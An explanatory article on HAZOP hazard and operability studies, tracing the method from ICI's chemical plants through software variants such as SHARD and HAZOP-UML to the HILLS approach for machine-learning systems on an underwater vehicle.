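# HAZOP Guidewords for Data Pipelines and Machine-Learning Models

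## How a HAZOP study works

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team searches a system's design for things that could go wrong, ideally before anyone builds it. For each part of the design, the team states what the part should do, then works through a short list of prompts (NO, MORE, REVERSE, OTHER THAN and a few more), asking what would happen if the part departed from its purpose in each way. Chemical engineers invented the method for plants made of pipes, pumps and vessels. Other industries, including software, adopted it later, and in recent years some teams have tried it on machine-learning systems.

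### Where it came from

The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In the early 1960s, process plants were growing fast and sometimes performed poorly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that closed for good within six months of start-up. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI examined the techniques it used to review designs and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the team.

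ICI was already using a technique named "critical examination" to question management decisions when Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, three days a week for four months. Flavell-While reports in *Trevor Kletz* that this revealed many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Crawley dates this work to 1964 and the first trial of the full method, which Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led on a boiler plant, to 1968.

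The first publication on HAZOP was a 1974 paper by H. G. Lawley, one of the ICI engineers who developed the method. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists three application guides that followed between 1976 and 1981. Also in 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the rest of the chemical industry began to take an interest in the method. Trevor Kletz, ICI's technical safety adviser, became its best-known advocate, and his 1983 book put the name HAZOP into print. He is sometimes credited with inventing HAZOP, though he did not claim to have done so. Flavell-While reports that he considered Gee's study the first recognisable one, and Kletz himself wrote that he had been too busy with the existing plants at the time to take much interest in the new one.

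The current international standard is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and usually cited by engineers as IEC 61882. It covers how to define a study's scope, prepare for it, run the sessions, write up the results and follow them through. Its worked examples extend beyond chemistry to an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding horns in a railway yard. IEC also notes in the definitions that the "material" a part of a system handles should be understood in a general sense that includes data and software, which is important for applying the standard to machine learning.

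### The vocabulary, on one cooling-water line

Lihou's *Hazard & Operability Studies* explains the terms using a pump that drives cooling water round a circuit of pipe.

The circuit is a *node* (IEC calls it a "part"), a section of the system that the team examines on its own. A node has to be small enough for someone to state its purpose, called the *design intent*, properly. IEC expects smaller nodes where the system is complex or the stakes are high. The design intent of Lihou's circuit is to circulate water continuously, at a given starting temperature and a given number of litres per hour. IEC defines design intent as a *range* of behaviour, so a flow that varies within its limits still meets the intent.

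A *parameter* is a property of the node that can go wrong, here flow or temperature. A *guideword* is a short prompt, such as NO, that the team applies to the parameter. Joining the two gives a *deviation*, such as NO FLOW. The 2001 edition of the standard defined a deviation as a "departure from the design intent". IEC dropped that entry in 2016, but the definition is still a good one.

A *cause* is anything that could bring about the deviation, and a *consequence* is what would follow from the deviation. Beginners often confuse causes with deviations. Lihou insists that pump failure is a cause, and that the deviation is the water no longer circulating. This matters because a team that starts from "the pump fails" may settle that case and never consider a closed valve or a blocked pipe, which would also stop the water. A *safeguard* is anything already in the design that prevents the deviation,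 detects it or limits its effect. An *action* is what the team wants someone to do about whatever the safeguards don't cover.

IEC gives seven basic guidewords and four more for time and sequence. Teams may add their own, but only before the examination starts.

| Guideword | Meaning in the standard | Illustration on the cooling-water line |
|---|---|---|
| NO (or NOT) | Complete negation of the design intent | No water circulates |
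| MORE | Quantitative increase | The water is warmer than specified |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | The water moves too slowly |
| AS WELL AS | Qualitative modification or increase | Oil travels round with the water |
| PART OF | Qualitative modification or decrease | The water lacks its rust inhibitor |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Water runs backwards through the pump |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The line contains some other liquid |
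| EARLY | Relative to clock time | Cooling starts an hour ahead of schedule |
| LATE | Relative to clock time | Cooling starts an hour behind schedule |
| BEFORE | Relating to order or sequence | The pump starts before the inlet valve opens |
| AFTER | Relating to order or sequence | Cooling starts after the heating step it should precede |

MORE and LESS concern amounts. AS WELL AS and PART OF concern composition. AS WELL AS means that something extra is present alongside what the designer intended, and PART OF means that some of what the designer intended is missing.

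### One row of the worksheet

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) sets out the order of a session. The designer puts up a drawing of one section of the plant and explains the section's broad purpose. The team picks a line, usually one that carries a major flow into the section, and marks it with a dotted highlighter line. The designer then explains the line in detail, the team asks general questions, and the discussion leader starts on the guidewords.

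Suppose Lihou's circuit cools a reactor whose contents give off heat, and the study leader raises NO FLOW as a deviation. The intent, deviation and cause in this row come from Lihou, and the other cells are illustrative.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FLOW | Pump fails | Reactor contents heat up; pressure rises until the vessel leaks or bursts | High-temperature alarm in the control room; relief valve on the reactor | Process engineer to work out how long the operator has after the alarm, and to assess a standby pump that starts automatically |

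The team fills in the row from left to right. The order matters most for the consequence, which Lihou tells teams to write down as though the design had no protection. In his example, a valve closes by mistake and sets off an alarm in the control room. A hurried team would record minimal consequences because the operator will respond to the alarm. A team that traces the full chain of events may find that the closed valve puts too much pressure on the equipment upstream, which could leak and catch fire unless somebody corrects the fault within three minutes. The team can then see that one alarm gives little protection.

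For the last column, Lihou prefers actions that remove the cause over actions that reduce the consequence. He warns against adding an alarm or automatic trip every time, since these also fail and need maintenance. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises the team to record the problem, name the person responsible for correcting it and move on.

HAZOP is qualitative. If a case is serious enough to need numbers, the team can use a separate technique, hazard analysis or "hazan", to estimate how often a hazard will occur and with what results. ICI was the first company to use hazan in the chemical process industry, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016).

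One row is rarely enough to cover a deviation. In a fuller example on the Ministry of Defence page, a pump moves fuel from a tanker to a ship at sea, and NO FLOW has three causes. A closed inlet valve cuts off the pump's supply, and the pump could then break and leak fuel into the sea, so the team recommends a cut-out that stops it when it runs dry. A closed outlet valve makes the pump overheat because the fuel has nowhere to go, so the team recommends a checklist of valve positions for the operator. A blocked filter would also make the pump overheat, but the team recommends nothing further because the fuel arrives clean and a blockage is unlikely.

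When the team can think of no more causes for NO FLOW, it moves on to the next guideword. After the last guideword, someone fills in the highlighting on that line and the team chooses another line. Once the team has examined every line in the section, it reviews the drawing as a whole with some additional guidewords. IEC also allows the team to apply one guideword to all the parameters before moving on to the next, and says that in principle the results should be the same.

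### Pairs that make no sense

Some combinations of guideword and parameter are meaningless. Lihou's examples are NO TEMPERATURE, which would be absolute zero, and REVERSE PRESSURE. For the cooling line, combining the seven basic guidewords with flow, temperature and pressure gives twenty-one pairs. Flow makes sense with most of the guidewords, but temperature makes sense with few guidewords other than MORE and LESS.

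Crawley recalls that in the 1980s many study leaders applied every guideword to every parameter, even when the result was meaningless, and that team members grew so used to this that they challenged any omission. Later, study leaders prepared a grid in advance and struck out the unrealistic pairs, so that the team could spend its time on deviations that could happen.

Striking out a pair is a judgement about the system, though, and Crawley treats the finished grid as a demonstration that its makers understand the process. If they strike out a possible pair, the team will probably never discuss it. Lihou similarly argues that CORRODE is a meaningful parameter, although it looks absurd because no designer intends a pipe to corrode. The designer does intend the pipe to last a certain number of years, so corrosion that would shorten that life is a real deviation.

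### What the method takes for granted

A HAZOP study assumes that problems are departures from an intent that somebody knows and can state. It also assumes that people who know the design can imagine what would cause a departure once it is described to them.

IEC calls the design intent the baseline for the examination. The study leader should make sure that it is accurate, but formally verifying it is outside the scope of the study. If the intent is wrong, the team will therefore measure every deviation against the wrong baseline. IEC also notes that most written intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, and it wants teams to consider foreseeable abnormal conditions as well, such as extreme weather or interference by outsiders.

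A guideword supplies only the deviation, and the team has to think of the causes. The New South Wales guidelines therefore overstate the method when they claim that guidewords ensure questions covering "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the intention. The Ministry of Defence page lists dependence on the team's knowledge among the method's disadvantages, so HAZOP has not fully resolved ICI's original complaint about its reviews. The page also lists a focus on single failures, which can leave combinations of events to other techniques.

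Crawley describes an accident that shows the difficulty. A saline-water tank on an offshore platform collapsed, and for some time the investigators could not explain why. They then ran a HAZOP on the drawings, and one guideword led a team member to the answer. Water had collected at the end of a sloping vent line and sealed it, so a vacuum could form in the tank. The drawings had shown the arrangement, but Crawley says an ordinary HAZOP done before the accident would "probably not" have found the problem.

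Still, the assumption is fair for pipes and pumps, because an engineer chose the pipe's diameter and can explain why, and operators have long experience of how pumps fail. Lihou adds that the guidewords help a team look beyond the obvious causes and give it a good chance of finding failures that nobody has yet seen in that type of plant.

### What changes when software learns from data

A programmer could write an email spam filter as a list of rules, such as blocking any message that mentions a lottery win. A *learned model* gets its behaviour from examples instead. The developer gives a training program many old messages already labelled as spam or legitimate, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its classifications mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and they may be hard to identify afterwards.

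The old messages are the *training data*. Each has a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give, in this case "spam" or "not spam". Labels often come from people, who make mistakes. For example, a user may press "report spam" to get rid of a newsletter she signed up for.

The *data pipeline* is the chain of steps that collects the messages, removes duplicates, attaches the labels, stores everything and delivers it for training. Once the filter is in service, a pipeline also has to deliver each new message to it in the required form.

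The filter also gives a *confidence*, an estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. The mail service might block a message if the filter is at least 95% confident that it is spam, and deliver it otherwise. The confidence is also a model output and can be badly wrong.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the developer trained the spam filter on ordinary office mail and a hospital then installs it. Genuine messages at the hospital often mention drugs and doses, as spam does elsewhere, so the filter starts to block them even though no component has broken.

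On the cooling-water line, anyone can point to the flow on the drawing, and an engineer chose the intended value. Part of the method seems to carry over to the spam filter, because messages move through its pipeline somewhat as water moves through a pipe, and IEC already counts data as material. It is less obvious which property of the filter NO or MORE should apply to. The intent is even harder to define, because the developer has only labelled examples and a general wish to stop spam, and nobody has written down the right verdict for a message that has not yet arrived. Anyone who wants to run a HAZOP on a component that learned its behaviour from data must first decide what to treat as "flow" and what to treat as "intent".

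## Guidewords for software and computer control

For protection, chemical plants once relied on relief valves and other mechanical devices, and on automatic trips built from electrical relays. By the mid-1990s, programmable electronics were taking over some of these jobs, including emergency shutdown and fire and gas detection (Brazendale, 1995). A HAZOP team can find a relief valve on the drawing and ask what happens if it sticks, but a computer appears there as a box with wires, which doesn't show what the program will do.

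According to Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, safety engineers long worked out what the whole system had to do to be safe, then treated the software as safe if it met those requirements, without examining how it worked internally. Growing complexity made this hard to defend. However, a computer is dangerous only through the equipment it controls or fails to control, as Broomfield (1997) points out in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*. A team studying software therefore has to find deviations inside the computer and trace the effect of each one on equipment such as a valve, a brake or a missile launcher.

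### From signals to data flows

ICI called its own version Computer Hazard and Operability Studies, or CHAZOP, though Pumfrey describes it as a checklist. The company drew the questions from its database of incidents and accidents, and from 1988 it applied them to every new programmable controller on its sites. They covered matters such as the power supply and control of the code, and Pumfrey considers them too general for analysing computer safety. A checklist based on past incidents also gives a team little help with failures that have not happened yet, which guidewords are supposed to help identify.

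Other engineers kept the guidewords and looked for something to apply them to. In 1993, Burns and Pitblado proposed three linked studies: an ordinary HAZOP of the plant, one of the programmable electronics and one of the human operators. In the second study, the team examined signals and actions using the words NO, MORE, LESS and WRONG. Pumfrey complains that the proposal doesn't specify whether these signals are inside the control system or only at its edges. Chudleigh described a more specific version from Cambridge Consultants. It used data flow diagrams, which show processes as bubbles and the data passing between them as arrows, and matched guidewords to the parameters of both.

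None of Burns and Pitblado's four words for the electronics refers to time. WRONG could cover a late signal, but a team may not read it that way. Pumfrey noticed this problem in functional failure analysis, a related technique in which engineers suppose that each function of a system fails in turn. Most engineers took "function provided incorrectly" to mean that the function had delivered a wrong value, so they overlooked bad timing.

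Software needs both standard pairs of timing guidewords, EARLY and LATE for clock time and BEFORE and AFTER for sequence. For example, a command to release a brake may arrive on time but before a command that it should follow.

The UK Ministry of Defence turned this work into a standard. Its draft standard 00-56 had named HAZOP as a technique it could require on defence projects, but there was no suitable guidance for such studies. The Ministry set up an interest group and then contracted Cambridge Consultants, which led to Defence Standard 00-58. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996) sets out the requirements in 19 pages and is meant to be usable for a HAZOP of any system. The guidance volume, the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), has separate chapters on the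 design representation, attributes (parameters) and guidewords. The Ministry replaced it in 2004.

### SHARD, step by step

Pumfrey developed Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) at York while the Ministry's standard was taking shape, and commented on its drafts. The node in SHARD is an information flow, meaning a piece of data that passes from one component to another. The method has ten steps:

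1. The analysts ask the designer to talk them through the drawing, including what happens during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from errors.
2. They choose one information flow, starting with the system's outputs and working back towards its inputs.
3. They write down what the data represents, its format and timing, and how the system generates and uses it.
4. They check that the flow would be safe if it behaved exactly as intended.
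5. They use a guideword to think of a deviation, and describe the deviation in full.
6. They look for plausible causes.
7. They work out the effects on the next component or, for an output, on the world outside.
8. They ask whether anyone could ever detect the deviation, and then whether the design actually detects it or limits its effects.
9. They accept the design, ask for further investigation or recommend a change.
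10. When they have applied every guideword to every flow, they summarise the findings.

Step 2 reverses the order in Defence Standard 00-58, which starts from the inputs. Pumfrey starts from the outputs because a computer can contribute to a hazard only through them. If no failure of a particular output would be dangerous, the analysts can pass quickly over everything that feeds only that output. Step 4 goes further than the IEC standard, which leaves verification of the design intent outside the study. Pumfrey tells analysts to judge safety against the system's purpose, because the written specification may be wrong.

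SHARD has five guidewords. Suppose a sensor on the reactor from the cooling-water example measures the temperature once a second and writes it to a memory location. A controller reads that location and opens a cooling valve if the temperature is too high.

| Guideword | Meaning in SHARD | Illustration on the temperature message |
|---|---|---|
| OMISSION | The communication never happens | The readings stop |
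| COMMISSION | A communication happens when it should not | The sensor sends an old reading again |
| EARLY | The communication happens too soon | The sensor sends a reading before it has settled |
| LATE | The communication happens too late | The reading arrives after the controller has made its decision |
| VALUE | The data is wrong | The message gives 80 °C when the reactor is at 120 °C |

One guideword can suggest several deviations. For example, a regular message might go missing once, every third time, or from some point onwards, and each case could have different effects. The following row covers the last case, using Pumfrey's column headings and illustrative contents.

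| Guideword | Deviation | Possible causes | Effects | Detection and protection | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMISSION | Readings stop while the reactor is running | Cable breaks; sensor program enters an endless loop; sensor loses power; operating system never gives the program a turn to run | Controller keeps reading the last stored value and leaves the valve closed while the reactor heats up | None, because the stored value looks like a normal reading | Attach a time to each reading, and open the valve if the latest one is more than three seconds old |

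Analysts look for causes using a rule that Pumfrey adapted from fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its causes. They first examine the flow itself, where they find the broken cable and the endless loop. They then look for hardware faults and bad inputs that affect the sender, such as the loss of power. Finally, they consider whether a working sender might receive the wrong instructions or never get to run.

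The effects column shows why the analysts have to follow a deviation from one component to the next. The sensor's failure is an omission, but it becomes a wrong value at the controller, which keeps using an old temperature as though it were current.

### How SHARD got its five words

The first version of SHARD was more elaborate. Pumfrey started from an existing classification of computer failures and planned a custom table of guidewords for each project, with different entries for each type of data and each way of transmitting it. A team of five tried this on an aircraft subsystem, but spent much of its time revising the table and analysed only seven flows in two days. The members said they would rather have used the basic failure classes directly, and thought the traditional HAZOP words would have been less relevant to software. Pumfrey concluded that guidewords serve mainly to start discussion,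 so defining them precisely can hinder it.

At that stage, wrong values still had two guidewords, one for errors that could be detected and one for errors that could not. While studying a computer-assisted braking system, Pumfrey and a colleague realised that a missing or late message could also be detectable or undetectable. Detection therefore got its own column, and the two guidewords became one. The braking study covered 73 deviations on nine main data flows and took about 300 hours, partly because design changes forced the two researchers to repeat much of the analysis.

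The evidence that SHARD finds real problems is encouraging but limited. The aircraft team confirmed a suspected hazard that was missing from an earlier analysis of the same system. In another trial at British Aerospace Airbus, the analyst found a fault that the project's developers had discovered only during rig testing, and the analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the cost figures. By 1999, two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD, but nobody had relied on it in a live industrial project.

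### HAZOP-UML and three robots

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies guidewords to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation software engineers commonly use to describe a system before building it. The paper uses UML because data flow diagrams show little of how a person and a machine take turns.

The method uses three kinds of diagram. A *use case* describes a task, such as helping a patient to stand, with the conditions that must hold before, after and throughout it. A *sequence diagram* shows the messages that pass between person and robot, in order, and a message can be a physical push on a handle. A *state machine* shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it change from one to another. Guiochet lists the guidewords for each element of these diagrams:

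| Diagram | What can deviate | Guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Conditions before, after and during the task | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, PART OF, EARLY, LATE |
| Sequence | Order of messages | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, MORE THAN, LESS THAN, BEFORE, AFTER, PART OF, REVERSE |
| Sequence | Timing of a message | AS WELL AS, EARLY, LATER |
| Sequence | Sender and receiver | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, REVERSE, MORE, LESS |
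| Sequence | Condition for sending a message | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, PART OF, LATE |
| Sequence | Contents of a message | NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, OTHER THAN |
| State machine | Destination state | OTHER THAN |
| State machine | Change of state | NO, NEVER |
| State machine | Triggering event | NO, OTHER THAN |
| State machine | Condition for the change | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, PART OF, EARLY, LATE |
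| State machine | Resulting action | NO, OTHER THAN, AS WELL AS, PART OF, EARLY, LATE, MORE, LESS |

Each pairing has a short interpretation. For a condition, NO means that the robot never checks it, and OTHER THAN means that the robot treats a false condition as true or a true one as false.

One of the robots, from the MIRAS project, was a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand, walk and sit down. Before it starts to help a patient stand, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the task and sit the patient down again. With NO, the robot starts on a low battery and stops partway, and the patient may fall. The analyst recommended working out the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. With OTHER THAN, the battery has enough charge, but the robot wrongly detects a low one and refuses to start, which leaves the patient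 confused but unhurt.

The other two robots were mobile bases with arms, designed to work near people in factories. The first, from the PHRIENDS project, could hand objects to a worker. The second, from SAPHARI, carried boxes of parts between shelves and workstations. In the results, a deviation counts as "interpreted" if the analyst found a meaning worth pursuing.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
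|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Deviations interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 120 | 72 | 50 |
| Messages in sequence diagrams | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 274 | 85 | 36 |
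| Hazards identified | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, with colleagues and outside experts checking the work. Guiochet takes this as proof that the number of combinations stays manageable. The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted about 42% of the message deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only about 4%, although Guiochet describes the projects as nearly equal in complexity. A different person did each study, so the difference may reflect the analysts as much as the robots. SAPHARI still produced the longest list of hazards. Many deviations lead to the same hazard. In MIRAS, for example, the analyst identified a patient losing balance because of the robot 70 times from the sequence diagrams.

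Guiochet also compared the MIRAS results with an earlier preliminary hazard analysis, done in a workshop by a safety analyst and robotics experts. HAZOP-UML found all the workshop's hazards and some new ones. The new hazards included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which the analyst found only through a use case, and frequent false alarms, which the analyst found only through the sequence diagrams. The state machine gave 215 more deviations, 161 of them with recommendations, but no new hazards. This is good evidence that the diagrams helped, but the comparison cannot show how many hazards both studies missed.

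### Software does not wear out

Software does not wear out as a pump's bearings can after years of use. When Pumfrey's analysts look for a cause within the software that sends a message, leaving aside hardware and bad inputs, the cause they identify is always a fault in the design or the code. Such a fault may do no harm until particular circumstances arise. The Ariane 5 rocket that exploded after take-off in June 1996 had a major software design fault, and Broomfield recounts that nobody had tested the software in the relevant conditions.

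This affects which safeguards make sense. A standby pump helps because two pumps are unlikely to wear out at the same time, but a second copy of a faulty program will make the same mistake given the same input. Hardware still matters. Pumfrey at first left it out of SHARD but had to bring it back during the braking study, where hardware faults and task scheduling proved to be important causes of dangerous deviations.

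The team can inspect the cooling line's physical pipe, but software has no physical equivalent, so the team depends heavily on its diagrams. IEC (2001) made an accurate and complete representation of the design a prerequisite for HAZOP, and warned that a study considers only the parts that appear on it. In the PHRIENDS study, for example, the analyst never used LESS THAN for messages sent too rarely, because the diagrams did not show how often the robot should send them. Guiochet also acknowledges that neither the diagrams nor the worksheets include conditions such as lighting, which might change both the deviations and their consequences.

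### What carries over to learned models

Much of the software method works for a learned model as long as the team examines only the model's inputs and outputs. The spam filter receives a message and returns a verdict, and both are information flows. The verdict can fail to arrive, arrive twice or arrive after the mail service has already delivered the message. An analyst can study these failures without knowing how the filter reached its verdict. Working backwards from the outputs also makes sense, since a wrong verdict matters only because of what the mail service does with it.

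SHARD gives less help with VALUE, the guideword where a learned model is most likely to cause trouble. Pumfrey offers extra prompts for the other four guidewords but found none for VALUE, because wrong values depend too much on the application. Some wrong values are easy to catch, such as a reactor temperature of minus 400 °C. But when the filter labels a fraudulent message "not spam", a simple check will accept the verdict because it is one of the two permitted answers.

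The search for causes used with other software only partly applies to a learned model. Like other software, a learned model does not wear out, and every copy has the same faults. But while an analyst can hope to trace a wrong value in an ordinary program to a particular instruction, tracing one in the spam filter leads only to the model's internal numbers, so the analyst also has to examine the training data and the labels.

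This also weakens one of the main ways SHARD saves effort, which is that analysts may dismiss a deviation if they look for a plausible cause and find none. For a learned model, failing to find a cause is poor evidence that none exists, because nobody can read the rules the model follows. It is safer to assume that any permitted output could be wrong for some input.

The biggest difference is in the design representation. An engineer can draw the internal structure of a learned model, but usually can't state in a sentence what each part is meant to do, the way the designer of a braking system can for each data flow. Without a stated purpose, a part has no design intent to which a guideword can be applied. A team can still draw the steps people designed around the model, from collecting the data to acting on the output.

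## Dividing a machine-learning system into parts that can be studied

In a system that contains a learned model, a team can look for nodes whose intent somebody can state among the components that run when the system is in use, the steps people took to develop the model, and the layers inside the model.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, use all three. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer itself in. The vehicle's cameras send pictures to a computer, which prepares them for YOLO, a widely used learned model that detects and locates objects in images. The vehicle then plans its path from the result.

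### Components, steps and layers

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) covers the same vehicle on an inspection mission and divides its software by run-time component. The modules read the sensors, estimate depth, build a map, detect objects, plan a path and drive the thrusters. The mission requires the vehicle to recognise every object on the inspection list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each object and dock safely. These requirements give the flow from object detection to path planning an intent, even though nobody wrote the detector's rules. The flow should supply the object's identity in time for the planner to react.

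This defines the intent only one picture at a time. For a classifier, *AI Hazard Management* (2023) similarly counts each misclassification as a violation of the intended functionality. A team can work with such a definition if the system has a narrow job, as in the vehicle's simulated test tank, which held only six objects. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) says more generally that "deviation" works, up to a point, for conventional systems because their scope is tight.

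Keeping the drawing accurate is also harder with a learned model, because retraining can change the model's behaviour without changing any box or arrow. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses SHARD, warns that differences between the implementation and the design can greatly undermine the analysis.

The main weakness of the run-time division is that the team's search for causes tends to stop at "misclassification". The drawing shows cameras and computers but not the person who labelled the training pictures, so the team has no node at which to ask why the model gets things wrong.

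Dividing the system by development step supplies those nodes, and their intents are fairly easy to state because people carry out each step for a reason. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, defines data processing as making the data usable by the model, and testing and validation as determining whether the model performs well enough to deploy. A team could copy either definition into its worksheet. The paper's list of stages starts with "value proposition", which includes asking whether an AI component would improve on the status quo, something an ordinary HAZOP would take for granted.

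How finely to divide the process is less clear. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps, from defining the problem to decommissioning, then merges them into five phases for its analysis. "Data preparation" is too broad for a HAZOP node, since the guideword WRONG could refer to a bad camera, a bad label or a bad cleaning script. A sensible rule is to split a step wherever a different person does the work or the work can go wrong in a different way.

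Layers are the easiest nodes to find. In a neural network such as YOLO, each layer does a fairly simple calculation and passes the resulting numbers to the next, so the network's diagram looks rather like a series of pipe sections. A layer's intent is hard to define, however, because usually nobody can say which numbers it should output.

### The three levels of HILLS

Qi and colleagues split the system into levels because they consider it too complex to analyze with HAZOP as a whole. They study the system level first, then the development process, then the inside of the model. The eleven nodes are specific to this vehicle, and another system would need its own list.

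| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | Feature extraction; object detection |

A *hyperparameter* is a setting the developer chooses before training, such as how strongly the training program adjusts the model after each error. In *feature extraction*, layers of the model turn an image into patterns useful for recognising objects.

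The list of nodes includes localisation, which means working out where something is. The vehicle does this under water, not during development, so localisation would fit better at the system level. The list also has no node for testing the model, although one of the main safeguards in the worksheets is a minimum reliability that only a test could confirm.

Three familiar guidewords get new meanings at the lifecycle level, and Qi and colleagues add five words for the lifecycle and inner levels.

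| Guideword | Status | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|---|
| PART OF | Redefined | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete |
| LESS | Redefined | There is a smaller amount of data |
| MORE | Redefined | There is a large amount of data |
| WRONG | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| INVALID | New | A data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| INCOMPLETE | New | A data value is incomplete |
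| PERTURBED | New | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| INCAPABLE | New | Nobody can label part of the data |

PERTURBED and INCAPABLE are the most useful additions. PERTURBED covers data that an attacker has altered so slightly that it still looks normal, which a team that thinks only about accidents may never consider. INCAPABLE covers a picture too murky for anyone to label, as distinct from one with a wrong label. The other additions are less distinctive. Burns and Pitblado already used WRONG for programmable electronics in 1993, and INCOMPLETE is hard to tell apart from the new meaning of PART OF. MORE is also awkward, because a large amount of data is a deviation only if someone has stated how much there should be.

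### From a wrong label to an erratic trajectory

Qi and colleagues call a problem at the lifecycle or inner level a *latent hazard* because it can cause harm only through the system that uses the model. For example, a wrong label in a training set cannot damage a dock by itself. The paper lists deliberate attacks separately as *threats*. The following table condenses the paper's selection of system and lifecycle rows.

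| Node | Deviation | Hazard, latent hazard or threat | Causes | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transmission | NO ACTION | Erratic trajectory | Sensor data briefly missing | Acoustic guidance; route planned in advance; maximum safe distance when uncertain |
| Data transmission | NO ACTION | Insufficient power | Sensor data permanently missing | Camera health monitor |
| Data transmission | PART OF ACTION | Erratic trajectory | Corrupted sensor data | Reliable camera |
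| Data transmission | WRONG VALUE | Loss of communication | Hardware breakdown; conflicting or late information | Hardware monitor; maximum safe distance when uncertain |
| Data collection | ATTACKED | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Checks on where the data came from |
| Labelling | WRONG LABEL | Low prediction accuracy | Labeller's mistake | Minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; sanity check of labels and ground truth |
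| Labelling | INCAPABLE LABEL | Low prediction accuracy | Incomplete data | Same as for WRONG LABEL |
| Data preprocessing | PART OF DATA WASHING | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Consistency check |
| Hyperparameter setting | WRONG SETTING | Inappropriate hyperparameter | Developer's mistake; unsuitable value | Sanity check; continued monitoring |
| Model deployment | ATTACKED | Robustness attack; backdoor | Disturbance inserted into the input | Training that makes the model less sensitive to small changes; tools that explain its outputs |
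| Localisation | NO LOCALISATION | Lost position | Sensor breakdown; mismatched hardware | Route planned in advance; common clock |
| Localisation | WRONG LOCALISATION | Mistaken position | Vehicle slips too much; hardware and model poorly combined | Route planned in advance; common clock |

Suppose someone labelling the training pictures repeatedly marks the docking cage as an oil barrel. The deviation is WRONG LABEL, and the latent hazard is low prediction accuracy. The safeguards at this level are a sanity check of the labels and a requirement that the classifier's reliability on critical objects stay above a value the worksheet calls X.

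If both safeguards fail, the vehicle enters the water with a model that misclassifies the cage. Qi and colleagues name misclassification as a possible cause of crashes and of failing to turn away from obstacles, but the system-level rows they print concern missing or corrupted data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* includes a row that links misclassification to its consequences. In that row, the deviation is WRONG VALUE in the flow from object detection to path planning, the cause is misclassification, and the consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection.

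The safeguards in that row are acoustic guidance, a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. Acoustic guidance is probably the strongest, because it uses a different sensor and can help regardless of why the classifier is wrong. Keeping a safe distance depends on the vehicle detecting its own uncertainty, and a model trained on consistently wrong labels may classify the cage as a barrel with high confidence.

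The reliability requirement appears at both levels, but it doesn't provide two independent protections. If the same person labelled the test pictures, the test will count "barrel" as the right answer and the model will pass. A node for testing would give the team an obvious place to find this problem.

The worksheet also leaves out how many labels are wrong. WRONG LABEL covers both a single wrong label among thousands, which may have no noticeable effect, and a consistent mistake about one object, which could make the vehicle useless for docking.

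### Linking the levels

After studying each level separately, the team has to work out which entries are related. Qi and colleagues suggest starting with the guidewords. If the same word appears at two levels, as in NO ACTION at the system level and NO LOCALISATION at the lifecycle level, the team should ask whether one deviation causes the other. It should also compare words when one includes the other, as with NO and PART OF, or when they have similar meanings, as with INVALID and INCOMPATIBLE.

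This connects WRONG LABEL to WRONG VALUE, but it also connects both to WRONG SETTING and WRONG LOCALISATION, so the team still has to decide which links are real. It can also miss real links, because a deviation can change type as it moves through a system, as the missing temperature readings did in the SHARD example.

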